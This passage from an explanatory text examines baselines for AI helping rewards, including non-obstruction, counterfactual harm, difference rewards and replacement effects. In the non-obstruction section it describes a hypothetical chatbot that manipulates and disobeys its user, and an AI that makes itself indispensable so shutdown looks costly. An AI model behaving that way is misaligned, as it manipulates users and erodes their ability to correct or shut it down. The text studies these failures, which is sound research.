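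Initial inaction requires less measurement than the starting state but more forecasting. The main attraction of the starting state is that the designer can observe it, whereas the designer has to estimate what would have happened without help. An error in that estimate can change whom the helper picks. If the designer wrongly believes that person 2 would reach 7 unaided, the score for helping person 2 falls from 4 to 0 and the helper picks person 1. With only one beneficiary, the same error would have cancelled out.

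### Comparing with the AI switched off

For an AI system, "doing nothing" can also mean being switched off. The alignment researcher Alexander Turner used this comparison to define non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive if turning it on leaves people no worse off than leaving it off, for every goal in some set that they might turn out to have:

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in the set

V_P is how well people would do at goal P if they pursued it. V_P(off) is the baseline for a helping reward, and the signed difference from this baseline must not be negative for any goal. This is a minimum standard, which an AI that changes nothing would meet.

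Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turned the idea into a formal test that compares a person's expected welfare under the AI's policy with their expected welfare if it shuts down, then repeats the comparison after changing what the person wants and how they behave. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It seems to do no harm, because it works out what the user really wants and shuts down whenever the conversation would be bad for them. But if the user simply wants the chatbot to obey, their expected welfare is −1, compared with 0 if it had shut down. A signed difference calculated for the user's original wishes would not have shown this harm.

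Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is non-obstructive if and only if it shuts down when the person asks and ensures that the person is vigilant. A vigilant person asks for shutdown whenever they would expect to be better off with the AI shut down. The equivalence covers only changes in the person's wishes and behaviour that leave them vigilant.

Carey and Everitt also point out a loophole that lets an AI make itself indispensable. Suppose Ana's welfare would be 5 if the helper had never come. The helper takes over her cooking and her contact with friends, and her welfare reaches 6, but switching it off now would leave her at 2. The helper is worth 4 points compared with switching it off now, but only 1 compared with never having switched it on. In their model, shutdown comes after the AI has made a decision, so the AI can affect the comparison. They close the loophole by adding a condition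 called caution, under which shutting the AI down must not leave the person's expected welfare below a neutral level. If the neutral level for Ana is 5, the helper fails this condition. But someone has to choose that level, which amounts to choosing a second baseline.

Another objection is that V_P(off) depends on how well people would act without the AI. Suppose Ana doesn't yet know whether she cares more about getting back to work or about recovering fully, and without the AI she would return to work next week in either case. That plan scores 10 if her goal is work and 4 if it is recovery. The AI could suggest part-time work, which would score 9.9 for work and 9 for recovery. A strict version of non-obstruction rules out the suggestion because 9.9 is less than 10, so the AI has to match the best result of a hasty plan. A designer could allow small losses, for example by requiring the AI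 to achieve at least 98% of the switched-off value for each goal. This would permit the part-time plan, but not one that scored 9 on both goals.

Assuming that people would act wisely creates the opposite problem. If we calculate V_P for an ideal Ana who never takes the wrong pill, the AI can leave her medicines in a dangerous muddle and still pass the test, because the ideal Ana would cope, even though the real Ana might not. The calculation has to use Ana's likely behaviour, including her mistakes, both with the AI on and with it off.

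These objections are more serious for non-obstruction as a training target than as an explanation. According to Carey and Everitt, Turner suggested it as an underlying reason for wanting AI systems that people can correct. A rough idea of how people would manage alone can be enough for that explanation, but a training reward needs an estimate of V_P(off) that stays accurate even when the AI is looking for ways to exploit it.

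## Comparing with a default action or an expected standard

For some jobs, switching a system off is a poor way to define the outcome without its help. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. The stepwise inaction baseline is especially unsuitable because it compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Comparing with doing nothing from the start may not help either, since the car is already moving if the agent takes over from a human driver.

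When a driving agent's baseline is to let go of the wheel and crash, a side-effect penalty can draw the agent toward the crash. A helping reward pushes the agent away from that baseline, but almost all of the reward is for not crashing, which the passenger would expect of any driver. Suppose a smooth trip is worth 10 to the passenger, a rough one 9 and a crash 0. Measured against the baseline, the agent earns 10 for the smooth trip and 9 for the rough one.

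A designer can compare with some ordinary action instead. Write ā for this default action and W_ā for the welfare the beneficiary would have had if the helper had taken it. The default-action baseline is then

b = W_ā

and doing nothing is one possible choice of ā. Compared with doing nothing, a clinician who withholds standard care has done no harm, because withholding care is doing nothing. *Counterfactual harm* therefore suggests a placebo as the default for judging a medicine, but a standard clinical policy for judging a negligent decision. For tasks like driving, Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe default, though they warn that this takes time and is not always feasible.

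### Benefit and harm against a default

*Counterfactual harm* splits the comparison with the default into two quantities:

benefit = average of max(0, W − W_ā)

harm = average of max(0, W_ā − W)

Nobody knows exactly how the same person would have fared under the default, so each average runs over the possibilities. Benefit is the clipped benefit with W_ā as the baseline, and harm is the part that clipping throws away. The paper proves that the two add up to the signed difference:

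expected W under the chosen action − expected W under the default = expected benefit − expected harm

To prove this, suppose an act leaves someone 3 points better off than the default. Its benefit is 3 and its harm is 0. If the act instead leaves them 3 points worse off, its benefit is 0 and its harm is 3. Either way, benefit minus harm equals W − W_ā, and this remains true after averaging.

The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, who fare as if untreated. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. In the paper's model, a patient's allergy has nothing to do with their resistance to treatment 1 or with their chance of recovering untreated. This is what would happen to 100 patients on average:

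| Outcome | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Recover only because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die only because of the treatment | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%. If recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. The signed difference is 0.3 for both, so a helper trained on it would have no preference between the treatments. A helper trained on benefit alone would learn to give treatment 2. For every 100 patients treated, treatment 2 kills 10 who would have recovered without treatment.

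This happens only if the designer clips the score for each patient separately. Clipping the group's average gives max(0, 0.8 − 0.5) = 0.3 for both treatments, because the ten extra deaths and the ten extra recoveries cancel out in the average. A designer can't tell from recovery rates how many patients a treatment killed, so rewarding benefit or penalizing harm also requires a causal model of how each patient would otherwise have fared.

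### Counting harm more heavily than benefit

Most doctors would prefer treatment 1. *Counterfactual harm* builds this preference into the score by subtracting an extra penalty:

score = W − λ × harm

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. Both treatments score 0.8 at λ = 0, but at λ = 1 treatment 2 scores 0.7 while treatment 1 still scores 0.8.

An investment example shows how this differs from ordinary caution. An AI assistant manages an $80 investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies by 20. An assistant with a penalty on variance never makes the clever trade, whatever the penalty's size, because the trade leaves the market's ordinary variation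 in place and the penalty counts that variation as if the assistant had caused it. A penalty on harm instead compares the outcome with leaving the investment alone. The clever trade is never worse than that default, so it carries no penalty, and the assistant makes it once λ exceeds about 12.

The researchers also applied the penalty to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default. At λ = 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. A dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by an estimated 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. These figures come from a statistical model fitted to earlier trials, and no trial can show how the same patient would have done on two different doses.

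Once benefit and harm have different weights, the default no longer cancels out of the helper's decision. In the model of the two treatments, 64 patients in 100 would recover under either treatment, 16 only under treatment 1, 16 only under treatment 2, and 4 under neither. If treatment 1 is the default, switching to treatment 2 therefore has a benefit of 0.16 and a harm of 0.16. The same is true in the other direction. The helper's choice then depends on the default as follows:

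| Default | Signed difference | Benefit alone | Extra penalty on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | No preference | Treatment 2 | Treatment 1 |
| Treatment 1 | No preference | Treatment 2 | Treatment 1 |
| Treatment 2 | No preference | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |

When one of the treatments is the default, a helper penalized for harm sticks with it, and a helper rewarded only for benefit switches to the other. Neither has learned which treatment is better. If a hospital happened to use treatment 2 first, a harm-averse helper with that default would keep giving it, even though it kills people who would have recovered untreated. A designer who adds a harm penalty should therefore have a reason for the default beyond habit.

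### When the helper owes something

Some defaults depend on what one person owes another. Suppose a friend could give Bob a set of golf clubs but decides not to. Most people would say the friend failed to benefit Bob but didn't harm him. Yet Bob would have been happier with the clubs, so the friend's decision counts as harm if we compare it with giving them. Philosophers call this the omission problem. *Counterfactual harm* resolves it by making "no clubs" the default, since the friend owes Bob nothing. But if Bob has already paid for the clubs and a shop clerk keeps them, the default is that Bob gets them, so the clerk has harmed him.

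If having the clubs is worth 1 to Bob, the rewards are:

| | Default | Hands them over, signed | Withholds them, signed | Hands them over, clipped | Withholds them, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | No clubs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clerk | Clubs | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the signed difference, handing over the clubs scores one point higher than withholding them for both the friend and the clerk. Both would learn to do it, although the friend earns a reward and the clerk only avoids a penalty. With the clipped benefit, the clerk earns nothing either way and so has no reason to serve a customer who has paid. Clipping is therefore a particularly bad choice when the default is something the helper owes, because the helper can only meet the obligation or fall short of it.

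The same distinction applies to the patients. Suppose a patient goes untreated and dies. If a bystander with no duty of care left them untreated, the default is no treatment and the harm is 0. If a doctor left them untreated when guidelines required treatment 1, the default is treatment 1 and the harm is 0.6, the chance that treatment 1 would have saved someone who died without it.

Using a duty as the default can also hide harm. Suppose the guidelines require treatment 2 and the patient dies of an allergic reaction to it. The doctor did no harm compared with following the guidelines, but the harm compared with no treatment is 0.5, because half of patients recover untreated. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, who have proposed a rival definition of harm, object that a default based on accepted practice would excuse a standard treatment that hurts someone by accident. *Counterfactual harm* replies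 that a default is only a point of comparison. Any action is harmless compared with itself, so to find out whether the treatment is dangerous, one should compare it with no treatment. This seems right as a matter of definition, but it leaves the designer to choose the default, and the reward formula will not show whether that choice was wrong.

The rival definition avoids choosing one default action. In simple cases, it counts an act as harmful if the person ends up below some default level of welfare and another available act would have done better. By this definition, treatment 1 harms 16 in every 100 patients, those who die on it but would have survived on treatment 2. *Counterfactual harm* objects that doctors would normally call treatment 1 less effective for these patients, and would call it harmful only if the patients would have done better untreated. A signed reward that used the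 best available act as its baseline would still rank the helper's options correctly, but no score could be higher than zero. The designer would also need to know the best act in advance, which is often what they hoped training would find.

### High standards and low standards

Ana's welfare would be 5 if nobody acted, and the helper can raise it to 6 with a routine call or 9 with full help. If the designer expects full help, the standard is 9, so full help earns 0 and the call earns −3. If the standard is 4, full help earns 5 and the call earns 2. Full help earns three points more than the call under either standard, so a strict standard is no worse for training than a lenient one when the reward is a signed difference and there is a single beneficiary.

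With clipping, a standard of 9 gives the helper no reason to help, because even its best work gets zero reward. A standard of 4 would preserve its incentive to help fully.

The standard also matters when the helper can stay out and earn nothing. If taking part lowers the helper's payoff by 2 points, a standard of 8 keeps it out even though it could raise Ana's welfare by 4 points, which would justify the 2-point loss. With a standard of 3, even the routine call earns the helper 6 − 3 − 2 = 1. If the call is all it can offer, the helper therefore takes part, giving up 2 points to make Ana only 1 point better off, which isn't worthwhile.

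A similar error can affect the choice of whom to help. Suppose one person would go from 5 to 9 with help and has a contract that promises 8, while another would go from 6 to 7 and has a contract that promises 5. Measured against the contracts, the helper earns 1 for helping the first person and 2 for helping the second. It therefore picks the second, even though its help would add four points for the first person and only one for the second. A standard based on duty is useful for judging whether a helper has kept an agreement, but the designer needs an estimate of what would happen without help to decide where help would do the most good.

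Everyday praise often depends on a standard too. In some psychological models, a person gets credit for doing better than others expected and blame for doing worse. A beginner who cooks Ana a decent meal earns more praise than a professional chef who cooks the same one, though she eats equally well. If a reward works this way, the expectation could come from a rule about what any helper should do or from what this helper usually does.

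### Which action to subtract

Researchers who study teams of agents usually treat the choice of default as a statistical one and look for the default that makes learning easiest. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer start with a clamped action, their term for a default action that the designer fixes in advance. It can be an action that nobody could take, as long as the designer can calculate its score.

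In *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, Wolpert and Tumer compared three clamped actions on a problem in which 60 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. Each run lasted 500 weeks, and they averaged the results over 100 runs. A night with y visitors scored y × e^(−y/3), which is highest at three visitors. The best possible week has three agents on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh, for a total of about 6.6. An even spread scores only about 3.4.

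| Clamped action | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Stay at home all week | Quickly reached a good score, below the best |
| All ones | Attend every night | Learned very poorly |
| Average | Attend one-seventh of each night | Quickly reached the best possible score |

Agents that received the whole group's score also learned very poorly. When the baseline is staying at home, an agent's reward depends only on how crowded its own night was. When the baseline is attending every night, the agent's own night cancels out and the reward depends only on the crowds on the other six. This adds noise that obscures the effect of the agent's choice. Using the average action as the baseline adds much less noise because it changes each night's attendance by only a seventh of a visitor, but the designer needs attendance figures for all seven nights to calculate the reward.

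The ranking changed with the task. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer varied the number of nights a week each agent had to attend from one to six, over 20 runs. At three nights, clamping to every night did almost as well as clamping to zero. At six, it did as well as clamping to the average action, because the two actions then hardly differed. The average did well throughout. The results suggest that a default works best when it is close to what the agent usually does. Using the same average throughout training therefore has a weakness. The researchers assumed that agents chose evenly among their options, and they expected this to fit the early weeks better than the later ones, when each agent had settled into its own routine.

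An average action is also risky when the middle of two good options is a bad one. A driver who passes an obstacle on the left half of the time and on the right otherwise has an average steering angle of straight ahead, into the obstacle. It's safer to average the outcomes than the actions. Wolpert and Tumer do this in what they call the aristocrat utility:

R = W − sum over actions a of π(a) × W(a)

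Here π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and W(a) is the welfare that would result if it did, with everyone else's actions unchanged. Under certain approximations, this is the difference reward with the least noise from other agents. It is hard to use because the reward depends on the agent's probabilities, which the agent changes in response to the reward. By the time the agent has learned from the new reward, the average in the formula is out of date. Wolpert and Tumer used the clamped average action partly to avoid this problem.

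### A default that improves with the helper

Later methods recalculate the average as the policy changes. Suppose the helper gives Ana full help on some days, bringing her to 9, and makes the routine call on the rest, bringing her to 6. The baseline is then the helper's own average result:

| Share of days with full help | b | Score for full help | Score for the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
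| 90% | 8.7 | 0.3 | −2.7 |
| 100% | 9 | 0 | −3 |

As the helper improves, the baseline rises and the same good work earns a smaller reward. The gap between the two acts stays at three points, so the helper still has a reason to prefer full help. But its average score is zero at every stage, so the designer has to measure progress by Ana's welfare instead. The score is also a poor guide to whether to keep the helper, because even a perfectly reliable one averages zero.

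This baseline depends on the helper's policy, so the usual argument that a fixed baseline cancels does not cover it. Castellini and colleagues give a different argument, based on how the agent learns. In a policy gradient method, each update changes the probability of the action just taken in proportion to its reward. Subtracting b changes the average update by

−b × (sum over actions of the change in π(a))

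The probabilities always add up to 1, so the changes in them add up to 0 and the term is zero. The baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. This works because the algorithm keeps b fixed during each update. If a designer compared whole policies by their average W − b, with b recalculated for each policy, every policy would score zero.

The argument is clear for a single decision but less clear for a series of them. Castellini and colleagues' method adds up the differences over many steps, and their proof assumes that the action being evaluated affects none of the amounts subtracted. But a helper's action today can change the situations in which it calculates later averages. The handrail soon counts toward both W and b, so the helper would still choose the one-off treat over the handrail, as it did under the stepwise baseline.

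Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients, or COMA, avoids this by subtracting estimates of long-term value. It trains a function Q that predicts the total future reward from the current situation and everyone's actions, and then scores an action by

Q(action taken) − sum over actions a of π(a) × Q(a)

With accurate predictions, the rail has a Q of 10 and the treat a Q of 2. If the helper chooses each option half the time, the baseline is 6, so the rail scores 4 and the treat −4. But the score is only as accurate as Q, and Castellini and colleagues used immediate rewards because Q is hard to learn with more than a few agents.

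COMA also needs a list of possible actions to average over, which does not exist for something like a steering angle. *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, 2027) replaces the average with a single action drawn at random from a record of the agent's past actions. The default changes as the record fills up with newer actions, rather than being learned directly. In a simulated highway task with three cars, the most common default for two of them moved from nearly straight ahead in the first 100 training episodes to a left turn by episode 100,000, as the cars learned to steer around oncoming vehicles. The third car's default moved from a left turn to nearly straight.

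After training, the new method's collision rate was 2.9% to 9.1% across four versions of the task, compared with 42.3% to 100% for COMA. This comparison is mostly weak evidence about the default, because COMA had to choose from five coarse actions such as changing lane, while the new method could adjust the steering by any amount. A fairer test gave every version continuous steering and changed how it assigned credit. Drawing one past action as the default worked better than a fixed default of steering straight ahead, the mean of 32 past actions, or a version of COMA adapted to continuous steering. Huang ran each experiment three times and did this comparison in one version of the task, so the evidence for the moving default is encouraging but limited. The record of past actions also includes the agent's early mistakes, so the default lags behind an agent that is improving quickly and gives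 it more credit than its current average would.

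## Comparing with what other helpers would have done

A default action specifies what the helper would have done instead, but not what anyone else would have done. In Ana's case, Ben's response matters more than the choice of default. The helper's credit is 4 if Ben stays at home in the comparison and 1 if Ben comes over.

### Two ways to remove the helper

Write W(h, o) for the beneficiary's welfare when the helper takes action h and the other possible helpers take actions o, with h = 0 if there is no helper. The others may react to the helper, so write o(h) for what they do when the helper takes action h. "Without the helper" can then mean either of two things:

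| Baseline | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | b = W(0, o(h)) | The helper is gone, and the others do exactly what they did when it was there |
| Replacement baseline | b = W(0, o(0)) | The helper is gone, and the others respond to its absence |

Ana's frozen baseline is 5 and her replacement baseline is 8.

An "inaction" baseline can be either a replacement baseline or a frozen one. If a designer reruns a simulated week without the helper, the simulated Ben will probably react to the helper's absence, which makes it a replacement baseline. If the designer changes only the helper's action and keeps every other action the same, as in a difference reward, the baseline is frozen.

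*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) introduces a measure of the part of an action's effect that reaches the outcome through a chosen set of other agents, here just Ben. With the helper, Ana reaches 9 whether or not Ben comes. Without the helper, she would reach 8 with Ben there and 5 with him at home. The helper's presence keeps Ben at home and is worth 1 point overall, but how we split that point depends on whether we measure Ben's effect with or without the helper. If we measure it without the helper, keeping Ben at home is worth −3 points and the help itself is worth 4. If we measure it with the helper, the effect through Ben is 0 and the help is worth 1.

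The frozen baseline also changes with the helper's choice, so it doesn't cancel when we compare the helper's options. Suppose the helper can only offer the routine call, and Ben takes the call as a sign that someone is looking after Ana. He then stays at home, and Ana reaches 6. With Ben frozen at home, b is 5, so the helper earns 1 for calling. If the helper doesn't call, Ben comes over and Ana reaches 8, but b is also 8, so the helper earns 0. The helper therefore learns to make a call that leaves Ana two points worse off. With the replacement baseline, b is 8 whatever the helper does, so the helper earns −2 for calling and learns to leave Ana to Ben.

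This doesn't contradict Tumer and Wolpert's result that a difference reward ranks an agent's moves in the same order as the team's score. Their result treats the other agents' moves as fixed, which is reasonable when everyone chooses at the same time, but Ben chooses after seeing what the helper has done.

### Sending help where nobody else would act

The best argument for the replacement baseline is that it directs scarce help to people who would otherwise get none. Suppose the helper has one free evening and could spend it with Ana or with Dora, who has no neighbour to help her. Dora's welfare would be 5 without the helper and 8 with it.

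| The helper visits | Credit, frozen | Credit, replacement | Ana and Dora's combined welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 1 | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| Dora | 3 | 3 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

With the frozen baseline, the helper goes to Ana and duplicates what Ben would have done. With the replacement baseline, it goes to Dora, and the two women end up two points better off in total.

The same reasoning applies when the helper's alternative is to save its effort. If a visit takes 2 points off the helper's reward and Ben loses nothing by visiting, the helper should leave Ana to Ben. Of the baselines in Ana's original table, only the replacement baseline gives it a reason to do so. After the deduction, a visit earns the helper 3 under the starting state, 2 with Ben frozen at home, 1 under the default action and −1 under the replacement baseline, compared with 0 for staying away.

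But Ben's time may not be free. If his visit also costs him 2 points, the best arrangement changes:

| Who helps | Ana's welfare | Total, Ben's time free | Total, Ben's time costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The helper alone | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Ben alone | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Both | 9 | 7 | 5 |

The helper should now go, since 7 is more than 6. But a replacement baseline calculated from Ana's welfare alone still gives it −1 for going, so it stays away. This happens because the reward leaves out the 2 points that Ben saves. The designer can correct this by subtracting Ben's costs from welfare in both worlds. The baseline then falls from 8 to 6, and the helper earns 9 − 6 − 2 = 1 for going. In general, when Ben would definitely come, the helper should go if its cost exceeds Ben's by less than 1, because its help is worth 1 point more than his.

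This baseline matters for any system that takes over work from family and friends. If the reward counts only the patient's welfare, a machine that does what an exhausted relative was already doing gets no reward, even though it relieves the relative.

Ben might also be unreliable. If he comes with probability p, the replacement baseline is 5 + 3p and the helper's expected credit is 4 − 3p. If Ben loses nothing by visiting and the helper loses 2, the helper should go when p is below two thirds. The credits of 4 and 1 are for the cases where Ben certainly won't come and where he certainly will. A designer who assumes that someone else will always step in can therefore do serious damage if p is actually low.

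### Head Start and its substitutes

Public services have the same problem when people can get something similar elsewhere. *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes* (Kline and Walters, 2016) studies Head Start, a publicly funded preschool programme for disadvantaged children in the United States. An experiment can compare families who were offered a place with families who weren't. But a family without an offer can send its child to another preschool, so the comparison group doesn't show what happens to children who have no preschool. Economists call this "substitution bias".

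Kline and Walters distinguish three effects that an evaluation might measure. The first is the effect of offering the programme, which some families will turn down. The second is the effect of taking part compared with a child's next best alternative, as in the replacement baseline. The third is the effect of taking part compared with having no programme, which is like leaving Ana alone with Ben frozen at home.

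About a third of Head Start's participants come from competing preschools, as Kline and Walters report. If the remaining two thirds would have stayed at home, the effects are related by a weighted average:

effect against actual alternatives = ⅔ × effect against home care + ⅓ × effect against other preschools

Suppose Head Start raises a child's test score by 6 points compared with home care and by nothing compared with another preschool. If two-thirds of the children would otherwise have been in home care and the rest in another preschool, the average effect is 4 points. Someone who mistook this for the effect compared with home care would understate that effect by a third.

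The smaller effect can make the programme look like a waste of money if the savings on other places are left out. Suppose a Head Start place costs the public $9,000 and each point on the test is worth $2,000. The benefit is $8,000 per child, so the programme returns about 89 cents per dollar. But a third of the children would otherwise have had places elsewhere. If those places cost the public $6,000 each, Head Start saves an average of $2,000 per child. Its net cost is then $7,000, and the return rises to about $1.14 per dollar.

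The real programme passes this test. Many of the competing preschools receive public money, and Kline and Walters found that counting what the public saves when children attend Head Start instead raised estimates of its ratio of benefits to costs well above one. This held under a wide range of assumptions about the preschool market and the value of higher test scores. These savings correspond to the 2 points that Ben keeps when the helper visits Ana, and an evaluation that compares with the real alternatives is incomplete if it leaves out what they cost.

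If a child gives up a place at another preschool to attend Head Start, and that preschool has a waiting list, another child takes the place. The public then saves nothing, but the second child benefits, and an evaluation of Head Start's own pupils would miss that benefit. Ben's free evening could have the same effect if he spends it helping someone else.

The programme's effect compared with the actual alternatives also depends on where the programme operates. In a town with no other preschools, its effect compared with home care would be a better forecast. A helper trained on a replacement baseline has a similar problem if its designers move it. If it learned to stay away in a neighbourhood full of people like Ben, it could neglect people somewhere else, unless it had also learned to check whether anyone else was likely to come.

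### How people judge replaceable helpers

The replacement baseline can seem unfair to a good helper, whose credit shrinks because of something Ben never did. Experiments on responsibility give some idea of how far ordinary judgement agrees with this baseline. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, asked people about a village where each ship needs one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. Participants saw three villagers who had built a ship together, and others who could have replaced them, and rated from 0 to 100 how responsible each of the three was for the success. Other participants judged a similar machine that needed three kinds of gear.

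The researchers predicted that people would hold a contributor less responsible when replacement was easier. They defined

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here n is the number of possible replacements and each p is the chance that one of them would have been available. With two replacements who each have an even chance of being available, replaceability is 1 − ½ × ½ = 0.75. If Ana has several neighbours like Ben, any one of whom would bring her to 8, her replacement baseline is 5 + 3 × replaceability, or 7.25 with two neighbours who each have an even chance of being available.

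Each of the three experiments had 100 participants after exclusions, half judging people and half judging gears. The first two used online participants and the third used Stanford undergraduates. The original paper described the assignment as random, but Wu and Gerstenberg (2025) reported in *Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'* that the first 50 participants in each experiment had judged people and the next 50 had judged gears. This weakens comparisons between the two groups. It has little effect on the main result, because every participant rated contributors with different sets of replacements.

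| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Model's correlation with average ratings, people | Same, gears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of replacements | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 2 | Number and availability of replacements | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 3 | As in 2, plus how available the contributor had been | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The correlations in the first experiment are less impressive than they look, because the number of replacements only ranged from 0 to 3 and the researchers chose the value of p that best fitted the averages. A simpler rule, that credit shrinks as the number of people grows, would also predict the pattern. The second experiment is better evidence because availability mattered even when the number of replacements stayed the same. A villager whose four replacements were probably free received an average rating of 63.3, compared with 69.5 when they were probably busy.

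The effect was small, however. In the first experiment, a villager's rating in the fitted model falls from about 88 with no possible replacement to about 60 with a certain one. In the second, it falls only from about 77 to 64. A replacement baseline would give no credit to someone whose certain replacement was just as good. Participants also differed. In the first experiment, replaceability best described the ratings of 32 of the 50 people who judged villagers, while a model that gives every contributor equal credit did better for the other 18. So most people seem to give replaceable contributors less credit, but still some.

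The third experiment tested whether people get more credit when they might easily not have helped. Instead, contributors who had been less busy beforehand tended to receive higher ratings, though the effect was clear only for gears, where "less busy" meant less brittle. Some participants assumed that a busy villager would have put less effort into the ship. That is a judgement about the quality of the work, which a helping reward would already count through W.

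A helper can also affect what others do, and people seem to give credit for that too. Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, in *Responsibility for influencing others*, ran three experiments with 50 participants each. Participants rated members of a group of five, where at least three had to vote the same way for a proposal to pass, or three gears had to turn for a toy to work. Some members could influence others. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average ratings were:

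| Experiment | Could influence others | Others could influence them | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes that others could see | 8.34 if they knew, 7.90 if not | 8.17 | 7.57 |
| Gears that could turn others | 8.43 | 7.15 | 6.73 |
| Mentors who advised voters | 8.29 | 7.14 | 7.32 |

Members with influence received more credit than independent ones in all three experiments, although everyone rated had contributed the same vote or turn. This result held up when Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis allowing the effects to differ between participants, but the differences between independent members and those open to influence did not. Mentors also received more credit when more of the people they advised had followed them. Their average rose from 7.86 when nobody did to 8.47 when everyone did.

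Under the frozen baseline, the helper gets no credit for this kind of influence. Suppose Ben doesn't know that Ana is ill, and the helper only phones to tell him. He comes over and she reaches 8. If we remove the phone call but freeze Ben at her bedside, she still reaches 8 and the helper earns 0. If we let Ben respond, he never hears that she is ill, so she reaches 5 and the helper earns 3. A helper trained on the frozen baseline would have no reason to learn to ask anyone else for help, even when that is the best thing it could do.

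These experiments measured how people judged responsibility after a decision, so they can't show which reward trains a better helper. They are more useful for deciding how to explain a score to people who may find it unfair.

### If someone else was about to save Bob

Suppose a lifeguard pulls Bob out of the sea, and a second lifeguard would have done so a moment later if the first hadn't. Measured against the replacement baseline, the first lifeguard made almost no difference to Bob, but most people would say she saved his life.

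The same difficulty arises with harm, where philosophers call it the pre-emption problem. In an example from *Counterfactual harm*, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so by the usual comparison, Alice did him no harm. People sometimes excuse themselves this way. Wu and Gerstenberg describe an experiment by Falk and Szech in which more participants were willing to have a mouse killed for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. In a market, a trader can reason that someone else would have made the deal.

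*Counterfactual harm* answers with a path-specific comparison, which follows the effects of an action only along chosen causal routes. For benefit, the formula is

benefit along routes g = average of max(0, W − W_ā,g)

W_ā,g is the welfare that would have resulted if the helper had taken the default action ā and the effects of this change had spread only along the routes in g. For Bob's clubs, we block the route from Alice's action to Eve's. Eve didn't rob Bob in the real world, so she doesn't rob him in the comparison. Without Alice's theft he still has his clubs, so the harm is 1. For the lifeguard, we block the route from her action to the second lifeguard's. He stays on the beach, as he really did, so Bob drowns in the comparison and the first lifeguard gets credit for a whole life.

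This is the frozen baseline with losses clipped. It tests whether pulling Bob out was enough to save him, given what everyone else did.

The baseline also depends on whose actions the designer freezes. *Counterfactual harm* describes an officer who sees one of his soldiers drowning near two enemy sharpshooters. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. A rescue attempt fails if both sharpshooters can respond, because the first shoots, and it also fails if we freeze both, because the second still shoots. But if we freeze only the first, who didn't shoot, and let the second respond, nobody shoots and the rescue succeeds. The officer then appears to have harmed the soldier, but only compared with a world that could never have happened. A designer needs a reason for freezing one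 person and not another, because otherwise the baseline can produce almost any answer.

One good reason to leave out the others' response is that it would not occur where the designer plans to use the result. *Counterfactual harm* also describes a drug trial in which untreated patients receive additional care. Suppose treated patients end at 7 and untreated patients at 6, but untreated patients would have ended at 4 without the additional care. The drug's total benefit is 1, and its direct benefit is 3. If the additional care exists only because of the trial, a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs to know the direct benefit. If ordinary hospitals would also give untreated patients more care, the total benefit better predicts what prescribing the drug would change. The other preschools in the Head Start study are like the additional care in ordinary hospitals, since families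 will go on using them after the experiment ends.

Sometimes the effect on someone else is the whole reason for an action. *Counterfactual harm* compares two stories. In one, Bob has $2 and Alice steals $1, which prevents Eve from stealing both dollars. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The stories have the same causal structure and ranking of outcomes. In both, the direct harm is positive and the total harm is zero. But most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first story. The paper's explanation is that she shot him because of what Eve would otherwise have done, so the effect on Eve belongs in the judgement. The causal model alone is therefore not enough to determine which comparison a designer should use.

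In a training reward, the choice has consequences that these verdicts on a single act don't reveal. Suppose the helper is in Alice's position in the marketplace, and it can also warn Bob, who then keeps his $2. The signed scores are:

| The helper's action | Bob keeps | Score, replacement | Score, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing, and Eve steals $2 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steals $1 first | $1 | 1 | −1 |
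| Warns Bob | $2 | 2 | 0 |

The frozen baseline correctly penalizes the theft, but it rewards the warning no more than doing nothing, because a warning works by changing what Eve does and this baseline leaves that change out. The replacement baseline makes the warning the best option. If no warning were possible, however, the replacement baseline would teach the helper to steal from people whom someone else was about to rob. A designer who finds that unacceptable should prohibit theft directly, because freezing Eve to rule it out also removes the reward for protecting Bob from her.

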